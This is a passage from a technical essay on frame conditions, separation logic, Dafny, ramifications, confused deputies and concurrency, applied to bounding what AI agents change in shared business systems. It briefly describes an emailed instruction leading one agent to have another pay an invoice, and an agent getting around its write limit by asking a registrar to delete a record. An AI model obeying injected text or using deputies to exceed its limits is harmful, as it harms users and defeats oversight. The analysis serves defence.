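Bob doesn't appear in any of this. A caller who cares about him applies the frame rule once more, with b ↦ 1 as R, and gets

In separation logic, {a ↦ 0 ∗ n ↦ 29 ∗ b ↦ 1} [a] := 1; [n] := 30 {a ↦ 1 ∗ n ↦ 30 ∗ b ↦ 1} means that if the separate memory cells at addresses a, n and b hold 0, 29 and 1, then setting the cell at a to 1 and the cell at n to 30 leaves the cell at b holding 1.

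The caller could have used a description of 10,000 other students instead. The author of the enrolment program doesn't need to know what else the memory contains, and adding library loans to the system doesn't change the proof. The frame problem that planners face doesn't arise in this form.

The symbol ∗ is stronger than an ordinary "and". Suppose Carol, whose cell is at address k, isn't enrolled either. The formula a ↦ 0 ∧ k ↦ 0 describes a store with a single cell that is both Ann's and Carol's, so enrolling Ann would also enrol Carol. The formula a ↦ 0 ∗ k ↦ 0 excludes this, because one cell can't be in both parts of the split.

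The proviso about variables is necessary because ∗ separates memory cells but not the program's ordinary variables, which the logic keeps outside the store. Let i be such a variable with the value 1. The triple {emp} i := 5 {emp} is true because the command touches no cell. Now let R be b ↦ i, which means that Bob's cell contains the value of i. Without the proviso, the rule would give {b ↦ i} i := 5 {b ↦ i}. That triple is false because Bob's cell still contains 1 after i changes to 5.

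### Why the precondition has to cover reads

In the logic of the frame rule, P has to describe the program's whole footprint, including cells it only reads. This may seem excessive, because knowing that the program doesn't write to Bob's cell should be enough to show that the cell stays the same.

The trouble is that what a program writes can depend on what it reads. Consider a program C that enrols Ann if there is room:

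if [n] < 30 then [a] := 1.

C writes at most to Ann's cell. Suppose that the logic let us describe only that cell and treated a missing head count as 0. Then {a ↦ 0} C {a ↦ 1} would be true, because 0 is less than 30. The frame rule would let us add a full course, n ↦ 30, and conclude

{a ↦ 0 ∗ n ↦ 30} C {a ↦ 1 ∗ n ↦ 30}.

This is false, since C leaves Ann out when the course is full. The extra part of the store affected what C did, although it was supposed to make no difference.

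Separation logic avoids the error by counting access to a missing cell as a failure. A triple is valid only if C never fails when it starts from a store that satisfies P. *Separation and Information Hiding* has a stark example, the triple {true} [x] := 7 {???}. *Separation and Information Hiding* (2009) points out that nothing can replace the question marks, because "true" doesn't guarantee that there is a cell at x. The work treats a precondition as a grant of rights, so a program may use an address only if the precondition covers it. For C, the precondition has to mention the head count, and a correct triple is

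{a ↦ 0 ∗ n ↦ 29} C {a ↦ 1 ∗ n ↦ 29}.

The postcondition has to repeat that the head count is 29, although C never writes to it, because the frame rule covers only cells outside the footprint. The author has to state and prove that a cell inside the footprint but outside the write set stays the same.

This adds little work when footprints are small. O'Hearn (2019) credits the frame rule with making such reasoning scale, because a proof about one component can be limited to the resources that the component accesses. MPI-SWS's *Basics of separation logic* explains that a specification need only describe the footprint to apply in any larger context. The work is greater for a program that reads widely and writes little, like an agent that searches a whole registration system before it changes one record.

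Other logics keep reads and writes apart. Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg developed region logic, in which a frame condition lists separately what a command may write, read and newly allocate. Their frame rule allows the command to read state on which the protected statement depends. C could then read the head count, and a caller could still carry the statement "the head count is 29" across the call, since C does not write to anything that the statement is about. (Programs that run at the same time raise a further difficulty, because another program may change the head count after C has read it.)

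### A modifies clause and its verifier

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, a program that tries to prove each procedure correct before it runs. Its procedures, called methods, declare their write sets in a modifies clause. A method for enrolling Ann might look like this:

```
class Enrolment {
  var active: bool
}
class Course {
  var count: int
  var limit: int
}
method Enrol(e: Enrolment, c: Course)
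  requires !e.active && c.count < c.limit
  modifies e`active, c`count
  ensures e.active && c.count == old(c.count) + 1
{
  e.active := true;
  c.count := c.count + 1;
}
```

The "requires" line is the precondition, and the "ensures" line is the postcondition. In the postcondition, old(c.count) is the count before the call. The back-quote in the "modifies" clause limits the permission to one field of an object. If the clause were "modifies e, c", the method could change every field of both objects, including the course limit.

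The verifier checks that the modifies clause permits every write in the body, and that any other method the body calls may change no more than this one may. It proves this for all possible inputs instead of running the method on examples. If the body also contained `c.limit := 40`, the verifier would reject the method even though the postcondition would still be true. A method without a modifies clause may not change anything that already exists, and the clause has no wildcard that permits every change.

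A caller's proof uses only the declaration. If a method calls Enrol, the verifier can prove that c.limit is unchanged because the clause doesn't list it. To prove that the count of another course d is also unchanged, the verifier must establish that c and d are different objects, which ∗ would guarantee in separation logic.

Dafny also uses reads clauses, in which a function must declare the parts of memory it depends on. A function computes a value and may not change anything. The manual's example is a function that tests whether an array is sorted. If a program then writes to a different array, the verifier can prove that the first is still sorted, because the function doesn't read the memory that changed. Unlike functions, methods may read anything by default.

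Some of the older difficulties remain. A modifies clause cannot name one element of an array, so if a course kept its enrolments in an array, a method for enrolling Ann would need permission to change all of them, and the author would have to add a postcondition that every element except hers is unchanged. A method with two branches also has only one clause for both, so the author needs further postconditions to rule out the wrong changes in each branch, as in enrolOrWait.

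Specification languages and verifiers differ in what they count as a modification. In Dafny, a method may not write to a field outside its modifies clause, even if it writes the value already there or restores the old value before it ends. SPARK, a language for critical software based on Ada, also counts writes. ACSL, a specification language for C programs, permits a change if the procedure undoes it before it ends. The definition of JML, ACSL's counterpart for Java, counts writes, but the verifier KeY applies the more lenient rule to the same clauses. If Bob's record is outside the clause, a procedure that deletes and restores it would fail in Dafny but could pass under ACSL. The same distinction applies to scoring an AI agent by its trace or by comparing the states before and after it acts.

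A method may always write to an object it has created, whatever its modifies clause contains. This exemption is sensible in a program's memory, because existing data can refer to the new object only if the method writes a reference there, and that write needs permission. It would be a poor rule for an agent on business software, where a duplicate problem record appears in everyone's search results as soon as it exists, without any change to an older record.

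### When another language does the writing

A verifier can check a write set only if it has access to the code. Much software calls functions written in another language, and the verifier must assume the frame conditions of those functions unless someone proves them separately. The same is usually true of an agent's tools, because the agent is given a description of each tool rather than its code.

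Cogent, a language for writing parts of operating systems such as file systems, shows what the separate proof involves. Its compiler translates a program into C and produces a proof that the C code behaves as the Cogent program specifies. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checks this proof. Cogent's type system allows each changeable object in memory only one active pointer (one usable copy of its address), which prevents harmful aliasing. Cogent has no loops, so engineers write loops and arrays in C, where the type system doesn't apply, and import them.

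Cheung, O'Connor and Rizkallah (2021), in *Overcoming Restraint*, set out what an imported function has to satisfy. Let p be the set of pointers through which it may write at the start and p′ the set at the end. For every pointer ℓ:

- Inertia: if ℓ is in neither p nor p′, the contents of ℓ stay the same.
- Leak freedom: if ℓ is in p but not in p′, the function has freed that memory.
- Fresh allocation: if ℓ is in p′ but not in p, that memory was unused before.

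Inertia is the familiar frame condition, v′ = v. This condition is not enough when a procedure deletes or creates things, because the set of things that have a value also changes. Leak freedom and fresh allocation cover deletion and creation, respectively.

For Cogent code, these properties follow automatically from a theorem about every program that passes the type checker. For C code, engineers have to prove them by hand, along with proofs that the function returns the right result and respects the types. The properties need their own proofs because a C function could return the right array and still overwrite a cell that belongs to another part of the program. An earlier verification of BilbyFs, a Linux file system written in Cogent, assumed that its C functions met these requirements.

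Cheung and colleagues replaced part of that assumption with proofs. They verified five array operations and a general-purpose loop. One of the operations, put, writes a value at a given position in an array. If the position is beyond the end, put changes nothing and the frame condition is trivial. Otherwise it writes to one cell, and the proof must show that each position has its own address. On a machine with 32-bit addresses, a big enough array could wrap past the highest address back to its own beginning. The definition of a valid array excludes this, which makes the frame condition easy to prove. Most of the work on the looping functions went into loop invariants, the statements that stay true on every pass.

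The proofs about C combine with the automatic proofs about Cogent. As a test, Cheung and colleagues wrote a binary search in Cogent that uses the C loop and the C array operations. They proved the whole program correct, with no remaining assumptions about its functions. The proofs for arrays and loops can be reused in later Cogent programs.

O'Connor and colleagues argue that proofs phrased directly in terms of stores and pointers are tedious, above all when a function has to break an invariant and restore it later. Their position paper, prepared for a workshop in 2023 and posted online in 2026, replaces the three conditions with one triple in separation logic. If p contains the pointers ℓ₁ to ℓₖ and p′ the pointers m₁ to mⱼ, an imported function C must satisfy

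{ℓ₁ ↦ – ∗ … ∗ ℓₖ ↦ –} C {m₁ ↦ – ∗ … ∗ mⱼ ↦ –},

where the dash means that the cell exists and may contain anything. The triple doesn't mention a single value, so it leaves open what C computes. It still implies inertia. Split the store into a part σ₁ that contains exactly the cells in p and a part σ₂ that contains the rest. By the triple, running C on σ₁ alone produces a store σ₁′ that contains exactly the cells in p′. By the frame rule, running C on the whole store produces σ₁′ together with an untouched σ₂. A cell in neither p nor p′ can't be in σ₁ or σ₁′, so it is in σ₂ and keeps its contents. Leak freedom and fresh allocation follow from the same split, because σ₂ shares no cell with σ₁ or σ₁′.

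The paper sketches this argument, which it says should let engineers reuse existing tools for verifying C, but it doesn't redo the array proofs in the new form. Cheung and colleagues also left several of the array functions in BilbyFs unproved, including those that create and copy arrays. These depend on platform functions such as malloc, which allocates memory. Any proof about BilbyFs that relies on them still has to assume that they leave the rest of memory unchanged.

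## What if a permitted change causes a forbidden one?

So far, the registration system has changed only what the agent asked it to change. Most business software also makes further changes by itself. Suppose the university stores each course's head count in its own field and its administrators have set up four rules:

- Head-count rule: adding or deleting an enrolment record changes the course's head count by 1.
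- Fee rule: a new enrolment record adds the course fee to the student's balance, unless the student has a waiver.
- Message rule: a change in a student's balance puts a message to that student in the outbox.
- Closing rule: a course whose head count reaches its limit leaves the list of open courses.

The agent still writes one record to enrol Ann, and its write set is still W = {enrolled(Ann, CS100)}. But the head count is outside W and rises with every new record, so every successful enrolment now breaks the frame condition, which forbids the task if taken literally.

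### The ramification problem

The head count, the fee, the message and the closure are indirect effects, which planning researchers call ramifications. The ramification problem is the difficulty of deriving such effects from general rules instead of listing them for every action. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a robot that takes a tea-cup out of a cupboard also moves the spoon in the cup.

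Listing the effects by hand soon becomes impractical. *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) gives the example of a switch that belongs to n circuits, each with a light bulb and a second switch. Covering every outcome of flipping the shared switch would take 2ⁿ⁺¹ descriptions, or 2,048 for ten circuits, and adding one rule could mean rewriting them all.

Deriving the effects from rules is hard because a logical formula doesn't indicate which change causes which. McIlraith (1997), in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, gives an example from a power plant. If the power supply and the pump both work and the pump is on, water enters a tank. When somebody switches on the pump, we expect water to flow, but the formula would also be true if the pump or the power supply broke at that moment and no water flowed. Minimising change doesn't rule out the breakdowns,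 just as it failed in the Yale shooting problem, because each outcome involves one change besides switching on the pump.

*A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications* (McCain and Turner, 1995) counts a change as an indirect effect only if the action causes it, not merely if the action and the rules together imply it. For example, one rule might be that anyone who is walking is alive. Dying causes a person to stop walking, but nobody can bring a dead person back to life by making them walk.

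### Rules that forbid the action

Some rules make an action impossible rather than causing indirect effects. McCain and Turner adapt an example from Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter, in which an emperor decrees that at most one of two blocks may be yellow. The second block is yellow, and somebody wants to paint the first one yellow too. The sensible reading is that nobody can do so while the second block is yellow. If the decree worked like the pump rule, painting the first block would instead change the colour of the second.

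McCain and Turner's definition separates the two readings. Let S be the set of facts before the action, E the action's direct effects and C the causal rules. A set S′ is a possible next state if it contains exactly the facts derivable from (S ∩ S′) ∪ E using C. In other words, every fact afterwards must have stayed the same or have a cause. Suppose the first block is now yellow and the second is not. Both colours have changed, and E includes only the first block's colour. If C contains the rule "in all circumstances, the blocks are not both yellow", it follows that the second block is not yellow, so this state is possible. If C instead contains "both blocks yellow leads to a contradiction", nothing follows about the second block, so this state is not possible. Two yellow blocks are contradictory under either rule. The second rule therefore leaves no possible next state, so nobody can perform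 the action.

The rule that CS100 never has more than 30 enrolment records is just as ambiguous. One system might refuse a 31st student, while another might make room by removing the student who enrolled last. An agent that expects a refusal might try the call to see what happens, and in the second system Bob could lose his place.

In *Representing Actions and State Constraints in Model-Based Diagnosis* (1997), McIlraith suggests that rules of the form "if A and B, then C" usually describe causes, and rules of the form "not both A and B" usually describe impossible states. She admits that she has no provably correct method for telling them apart. For a registration system, the safest way to classify a rule is to check what the software does when a call would break it.

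### Compiling the fee rule

McIlraith's solution turns causal rules into successor state axioms, which list everything that can make a state variable true or false. It works only if the variables fall into layers where each rule determines one variable from variables in lower layers, so the dependencies cannot form a cycle.

The fee rule meets this restriction. To keep to true-or-false variables, let "charged" mean that Ann's balance includes a fee for CS100. The variables "enrolled" and "waiver" also concern Ann and this course. The rule is

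enrolled(s) ∧ ¬waiver(s) → charged(s).

Suppose the tools enrol and drop change "enrolled", the tool waive grants a waiver, and the tool refund removes the fee. The lower layer contains "enrolled" and "waiver", whose axioms are

enrolled(do(a, s)) ≡ a = enrol ∨ (enrolled(s) ∧ a ≠ drop)

waiver(do(a, s)) ≡ a = waive ∨ waiver(s).

The next step is to collect everything that can change "charged". The rule makes it true, and a refund makes it false. If nothing else can change it, then

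charged(do(a, s)) ≡ (enrolled(do(a, s)) ∧ ¬waiver(do(a, s))) ∨ (charged(s) ∧ a ≠ refund).

The right-hand side still refers to the situation after the action. Replacing those parts with the lower layer's axioms gives

charged(do(a, s)) ≡ ((a = enrol ∨ (enrolled(s) ∧ a ≠ drop)) ∧ a ≠ waive ∧ ¬waiver(s)) ∨ (charged(s) ∧ a ≠ refund).

A program can now predict whether Ann will owe the fee from what is true before the action. If a is enrol, the axiom reduces to ¬waiver(s) ∨ charged(s), so Ann owes the fee after enrolling unless she has a waiver and did not already owe it. If a is drop, it reduces to charged(s), so a student who already owed the fee still owes it after leaving the course. Neither effect is written in a tool's description. The preconditions must also rule out a refund while Ann is enrolled without a waiver, because the refund would contradict the rule.

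With many layers, the substitutions can produce extremely long axioms, in which case McIlraith suggests stopping before the last step. The method also needs the closed-system assumption, which she considers reasonable for a device with a fixed number of parts in a controlled environment.

Many registration systems violate the restriction on cycles because they enrol the first person on the waiting list whenever a course has room. Enrolments then determine the head count, which in turn determines enrolments. Strass and Thielscher (2010) extended the compiling approach to cycles by adding a formula for each loop, which stops effects in the loop from justifying one another.

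The message rule is awkward for a different reason, which is that the system sends the message because Ann's balance changed, and a state in which she has a fee but no message breaks no rule. In *A Constructive Approach to the Ramification Problem*, Van Belleghem, Denecker and Theseider Dupré (2002) object that researchers still derive causal laws from rules about permissible states, or use those laws only to repair states that break such rules.

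### Direct writes or total effects

Thielscher's method suits rules that react to changes. It keeps a record of the current state and of the effects so far, and applies one causal relationship at a time. A relationship applies if its cause is among the effects, its condition is true and its result is not yet true. Following the university's rules in this way, from 29 enrolment records and with no waiver for Ann, gives:

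1. The agent's call changes enrolled(Ann, CS100).
2. The head-count rule changes size(CS100) from 29 to 30, and the fee rule changes balance(Ann).
3. The message rule changes the outbox, and the closing rule changes open(CS100).
4. No rule reacts to a message or a closure, so the computation stops.

In total, five variables change. The effect depends on the state, because a course with 20 students would have stayed open, and a waiver would have prevented both the fee and the message.

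A limit can apply to the agent's direct writes or to the total effect. If it covers only direct writes, the agent can enrol Ann, and an enforcement point can check each write without using the university's rules. But the agent can also drop Ann and enrol her again, which charges her a second fee although her balance is outside W. A limit on the total effect prevents this, but it also blocks every ordinary enrolment, because enrolling a student charges a fee.

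Adding the other four variables to W would make enrolment possible, but the agent could then write to them directly and, for example, clear Ann's balance. It is better to put these variables in a separate set C, which may change only as a consequence of a permitted write. The limit then has two parts:

direct effects ⊆ W, and total effects ⊆ W ∪ C.

| What the agent tries | Direct effects in W | Total effects in W | Total effects in W ∪ C | Both parts of the limit |
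|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrol Ann | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Clear Ann's balance | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Drop Ann and enrol her again | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Delete Bob's record | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The two-part limit still allows the second fee, because it specifies which variables may change but doesn't limit their values. A postcondition requiring Ann's balance to rise by exactly one fee would rule out the second fee.

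Dafny's verifier counts the changes a method makes by calling other methods, but those calls are written in the code, whereas nothing in the agent's call indicates the fee rule.

### When the rules are hidden

In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for tasks such as IT support and equipment tracking. Their installation has more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows. In one example, an agent has to assign two pieces of equipment to a user whose security clearance is high enough for both. One workflow lowers the clearance of anybody with more than three pieces of equipment. A second workflow then takes away any equipment that requires a higher clearance than the user now has, but the agent sees only that its calls succeeded.

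Giving agents a log of every database change raised their task completion rate by up to seven times. Gupta and colleagues caution that such logs are slow and expensive and often require special access. The logs also arrive after the change, so an agent can't use them to check beforehand whether a call would exceed its limit.

Predicting what a change will cause requires the rules themselves, which administrators can often read. In *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the changes that an action would set off. On a scale where 100 means the predicted changes match the actual ones perfectly, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 42 with the relevant rules and about 10 without them. Three other leading models of the time scored similarly. A score of 42 is much too low for deciding whether a call stays within a limit. An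 ordinary program that follows the rules, as in the enrolment example, should do better. However, Nair and colleagues point out that some outcomes also depend on the order in which the platform runs its rules, which the configuration doesn't fully reveal.

Administrators also keep changing the rules, so a set of total effects can go out of date. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) tests whether agents can adapt to such changes. Its system has 25 hidden rules in four chains, in which one rule triggers the next, and the rules change between versions of the system.

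### Permission and authority

Researchers in computer security made a similar distinction between direct and total effects. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) uses "permission" for what a program may do directly to the things it can access, and "authority" for everything it can bring about, including through other programs. If Alice may read a file and sends copies to Bob, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission. Miller and Shapiro adapted the distinction from earlier work by Matt Bishop and Lawrence Snyder. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposed formal definitions for a small programming language.

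Ann's agent has permission to change one record, but it has authority over five variables. Permissions are easier to list, though people mostly care about authority. Ann, for example, has to pay the fee whichever program charged it.

Miller and Shapiro describe two ways to estimate authority. The first considers only the permissions and assumes that every program might do anything its permissions allow. This gives either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". For the registration system, the answer is nearly always "maybe", because the agent can send requests to software that is allowed to write to every record. The second way also considers what some of the programs actually do, and was used to find the five variables in the enrolment example. Its answer is much more useful, but it can be wrong if someone has misunderstood or changed a rule.

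A program between an agent and a database can also reduce the agent's authority. A tool might have permission to edit the whole database but accept only requests to enrol Ann in a course that has room. An agent that can reach the database only through this tool can make only those enrolments, so its authority is far narrower than the tool's permission.

### The confused deputy

Such a tool can also misuse its permissions on somebody else's behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. A compiler, which translates source code into machine code, had permission to write to its own directory because it kept statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but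 the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing data.

The compiler was acting with two sets of permissions, its own for the statistics and the user's for the debugging output, and it couldn't indicate which one it meant to use. If the system accepts a write that either set allows, the billing data is lost. If it requires both sets to allow the write, the billing file is safe, but the compiler can't record its statistics, because the user isn't allowed to write those either. The system has to check each write against the set of permissions meant for that write.

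Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user would give the program a capability for the output file instead of typing its name, and a user without permission to write to the billing file would have no capability for it. Miller and Shapiro find the same difference between two Unix commands. To copy a file, `cp` receives two names as text, so it needs access to any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the `cat` program receives two files that are already open and needs no access to any other files.

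An AI agent can easily become a confused deputy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines this using a set R of pairs, each consisting of a party and something it may access. An agent is a confused deputy if it accesses a resource r for a user when (user, r) ∉ R but (agent, r) ∈ R. In the paper's example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salary, and the agent looks up the figures with its own access. Checking the employee's permissions would prevent this. The same check would be too strict when Ann enrols, because the system then has to change the head count, which she may not edit.

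In Hardy's example, the person running the compiler supplied the file name, but sometimes the request doesn't come from the user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains a request for payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finances, without mentioning that the user allowed only reading, and the second agent pays. The payment service can check that the caller's credentials are valid, but it can't detect that the instruction came from an email.

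### When a person reads the message

The enrolment computation stopped at the outbox because messages don't trigger any rules, but Ann may react to the message. She may see the fee and drop the course, which changes the head count again, or complain to the registrar, who can change almost anything.

Thielscher begins his paper with a chain of effects that passes through a person. Somebody flips a switch, the light goes out, and a person in the dark runs into a chair. The chair falls into a television set, which implodes and sets off the fire alarm. He informally suggests that a single step should cover what happens until somebody has a chance to intervene, for instance by catching the chair. By this standard, the enrolment's effects end with the message, and whatever Ann does next is a new action. Miller and Shapiro's model has a similar boundary, because it includes the devices programs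 use to reach the outside world but not what happens beyond them.

Stopping there seems right for a limit on the agent. Ann's reactions aren't listed in any configuration file, and a limit that covered everything she or the registrar might do would block nearly every message. But an agent that may write its own messages could get around the limit. If it cannot delete Bob's record, it could ask the registrar to do it, and if she trusts the request, she becomes the deputy. A receipt to Ann with fixed wording is much less risky in this way than a free-form request to someone who can edit every record, so it makes sense to limit recipients and wording as well as the number of messages.

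Sometimes the reader is another AI agent, like the one that paid the invoice. It could in principle refuse, but the text of the message may determine what it does. Nobody can look up its reactions in a list of rules, so the only reliable estimate is that the message might change anything that agent has permission to change.

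## What goes wrong when others read and write the same state?

The state around an agent also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. In a registration system, students enrol themselves, staff correct records, and other people run their own agents. Shared state is the set of state variables that other parties can also read or write, and it includes nearly all the variables in such a system.

Other programs can't change a procedure's local variables. If the procedure stores 29 in one, the variable will still hold 29 when the procedure next reads it. Jones, in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983), calls programs "isolated" if they can treat all their variables this way. Isolated programs can share a machine because the operating system keeps other programs out of their memory. For simple variables, checking which names each program mentions is enough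 to rule out interference. O'Hearn's 2004 talk *Resources, Concurrency and Local Reasoning* points out that such checks can't rule it out once programs use pointers.

An agent's context, the text that the model receives at each step, is the closest thing it has to a local variable. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's local state from its environment by who can change it. Only the agent can directly change its context, but others can change its mailbox and the files and databases it works on. For example, Ann's agent may enrol her in the course before it reads her message saying that she no longer wants it.

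When an agent counts 29 records in a course, the number stays in its context. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CoAgent* that the model will treat such a number as current until it reads the records again or somebody tells it about a change. In the meantime, anyone else with access can change the course without changing the number in the agent's context.

### Two agents and one free place

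Suppose that Ann and Carol each ask an agent for a place in CS100, which has 29 enrolment records and a limit of 30. Set aside the automatic rules for fees and messages. The system counts the records whenever someone asks, and it accepts any new record, leaving it to whoever adds the record to respect the limit. The write sets are

W_A = {enrolled(Ann, CS100)} and W_C = {enrolled(Carol, CS100)}.

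The agents then act in this order:

| Step | Ann's agent | Carol's agent | Records afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counts 29 records | | 29 |
| 2 | | Counts 29 records | 29 |
| 3 | Adds Ann's record | | 30 |
| 4 | | Adds Carol's record | 31 |

The two write sets don't overlap, and each agent changes only the variable in its own set. Both frame conditions therefore hold, if we apply each one only to its own agent's changes. Both postconditions also hold, because Ann and Carol have their places. But the course now has 31 students, which breaks the invariant that it never has more than 30.

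The failure lies between steps 2 and 4. Carol's agent checked its precondition at step 2, when it was true, and relied on it at step 4, when Ann's record had made it false. This is interference, in which one party's change makes false what another party had checked and relied on. To count the records, each agent had to read whether every student was enrolled, including the other agent's student. If R_A and R_C are the sets of variables that the agents read, then

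W_A ∩ W_C = ∅, but W_A ∩ R_C = {enrolled(Ann, CS100)} and W_C ∩ R_A = {enrolled(Carol, CS100)}.

The agents' footprints overlap even though their write sets are disjoint. Database researchers call this failure write skew. It could not have happened if the agents had run one after the other, because the second would have counted 30 records and stopped. Lyu and colleagues therefore consider a concurrent run correct if running the agents one at a time, in some order, could have produced the same result. Database researchers call this standard serializability.

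If the system kept the head count in its own field, a different error could occur. Both agents would read 29 and write 30, leaving 31 records but a head count of 30. Yang and colleagues call this a lost update, because the later write silently discards the earlier one. Comparing the agents' write sets would reveal this conflict, since both would contain the head count.

Lyu and colleagues measured a failure like the first one on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs a company's services. One agent had to find every service running a faulty version and restore the correct one. Another had to make a trial copy, or "canary", of a service called geo, using whatever version geo was running. The repair agent listed the services before the copy existed, and the other agent read geo's version before the repair. Both reported success, but the copy ran the faulty version and would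 receive users' traffic at the next release.

Here too the two agents' writes didn't overlap, since one repaired existing services and the other created a new one. In Anthropic's Claude Code, agents that work in parallel are instructed to keep to separate files. Lyu and colleagues argue that this instruction wouldn't have helped: "Partitioning constrains writes; the bug is in reads."

### The parallel rule

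Concurrent separation logic extends the frame rule's idea of separate pieces of memory to programs that run at the same time. Its main rule, as Brookes and O'Hearn, in *Concurrent Separation Logic* (2016), present it for two programs, is to infer from

{P₁} C₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} C₂ {Q₂}

that

{P₁ ∗ P₂} C₁ ∥ C₂ {Q₁ ∗ Q₂},

where C₁ ∥ C₂ means that the two programs run in parallel. MPI-SWS's *Concurrency & Local Reasoning* adds a condition for ordinary variables, which ∗ doesn't separate: neither program may change a variable that the other's proof or code mentions. With the rule, one can prove each program correct as if the other didn't exist. Brookes and O'Hearn's example is a sorting program that splits an array in half and sorts both halves at once.

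The rule would work for a course without a limit. As before, a and k are the addresses of Ann's and Carol's cells, which hold 1 for an enrolled student and 0 otherwise. The agents' programs are then [a] := 1 and [k] := 1, and the rule gives

{a ↦ 0 ∗ k ↦ 0} [a] := 1 ∥ [k] := 1 {a ↦ 1 ∗ k ↦ 1}.

With a limit, each program has to count the enrolled students first, so its precondition must cover every cell it reads. Let E describe all the other students' cells, of which 29 contain 1. Both programs have the precondition

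P = a ↦ 0 ∗ k ↦ 0 ∗ E.

To combine them, the rule requires P ∗ P, which describes a store with two separate parts that both contain the cell at a. No store can be split that way, so the conclusion doesn't apply to any state in which the agents could start.

Replacing ∗ with an ordinary "and" would make the rule unsound, even though P ∧ P is just P. Ann's program, considered alone, ends with a ↦ 1 ∗ k ↦ 0 ∗ E, and Carol's ends with a ↦ 0 ∗ k ↦ 1 ∗ E. The altered rule would prove that both descriptions are true at the end, which is impossible. Later versions of the logic allow programs to share cells that none of them writes, but here each program writes a cell that the other reads.

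### Testing each write against the other proof

Owicki and Gries (1976), in *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I*, do use an ordinary "and", but they require an additional test. One first proves each program correct alone, writing down what has to be true before each step and at the end. One then checks that no write in the other program can make any of these statements false. For a statement P in one proof and a write T in the other program, the test is

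{P ∧ pre(T)} T {P},

where pre(T) is what the other proof establishes just before T.

Let N be the number of records in CS100. In the proof for Ann's agent, the statement after the count is N ≤ 29, and the statement after the write is N ≤ 30. T is the addition of Carol's record, and pre(T) is also N ≤ 29.

- For P = (N ≤ 30), the test succeeds. T starts with at most 29 records and adds one.
- For P = (N ≤ 29), the test fails. If there are 29 records, T makes it 30.

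The test thus detects the gap between counting and writing. Owicki and Gries say that a failed test means either that the program is wrong or that its proof needs weaker statements. Here the program is wrong, because weakening N ≤ 29 to N ≤ 30 would make the statement safe from Carol's agent, but adding Ann's record would then guarantee only N ≤ 31.

Their language has a statement for closing such gaps, "await B then S", which waits until B is true and then runs S as one indivisible step. Ann's agent could use

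await true then (if N < 30 then add Ann's record).

Nothing can happen between the count and the write, so the test skips the statement N ≤ 29. If Carol's agent also counts and writes without interruption, both agents preserve the invariant N ≤ 30, and whichever goes second adds nothing. Owicki and Gries used "await" to describe simpler mechanisms such as locks. They did not want programming languages to adopt it because they considered it too powerful to implement efficiently.

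The method requires the text and proof of every program that shares the state. Ann's university might have these for its own software, but not for the agent Carol brings. A language model also chooses its writes as it runs, so nobody can list them beforehand. One could test each statement against every write the agent's tools allow, assuming the write could happen at any time, but few useful statements would pass. Each program added to the system also requires more tests.

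### Promises about what others may change

Jones objected that the non-interference test comes too late, when a failure may undo work that people have already built on. He put the assumptions about interference into each program's specification. A rely condition describes the changes that a program can tolerate from others, and a guarantee condition restricts the changes that it makes itself. Both compare an earlier state σ with a later state σ′. Two programs can run together if each one's guarantee implies the other's rely condition:

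guar_C(σ, σ′) → rely_A(σ, σ′), and guar_A(σ, σ′) → rely_C(σ, σ′).

In Jones's main example, several processes search an array for the first element with some property. They share a variable t that holds the lowest position found so far. Each process relies on the others never to raise t, and guarantees that it will change t only to a lower position whose element has the property. Other processes can therefore change t while a process works, as long as they only lower it.

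Ann's agent can tolerate students leaving CS100 after it has counted, but not students joining, so its rely condition is N′ ≤ N. Carol's agent can use its frame condition as a guarantee that it will change no enrolment except Carol's. But this doesn't imply N′ ≤ N, because adding Carol's record raises N. One can find this mismatch by comparing the specifications, before anybody has written a program.

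One repair is to let only one booking program add records. Everyone else guarantees N′ ≤ N, so the booking program can count and then write without interference, as long as it handles one request at a time. Jones's own example ends similarly. When a process has to compare its position with t and then store that position, he gives t to a separate task that accepts requests and stores only lower values.

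This method needs other parties to make promises and keep them, but it doesn't need their code. If a promise is broken, the specification places no limit on what the program may do. Jones reads a specification without rely and guarantee conditions as relying on nothing changing and guaranteeing nothing. Two programs specified this way never match, because each relies on a guarantee the other doesn't give. Most agents that share a business system today are presumably in this position, since their designers have never exchanged any conditions.

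### Invariants on shared resources

Peter O'Hearn's method, published in 2007, gives the shared cells to neither program. They belong to a resource, which works like a lock, and the author attaches an invariant RI to it. A program can use the cells only inside a section of code that holds the lock. When it enters, it may assume RI, and it must make RI true again before it leaves. Without the optional condition for waiting, Brookes and O'Hearn's rule is to infer from

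{P ∗ RI} C {Q ∗ RI}

that

{P} with r do C {Q}.

For CS100, the resource r holds every student's enrolment cell, and RI also requires that at most 30 of them contain 1. Ann's program becomes

with r do (if fewer than 30 cells contain 1 then [a] := 1).

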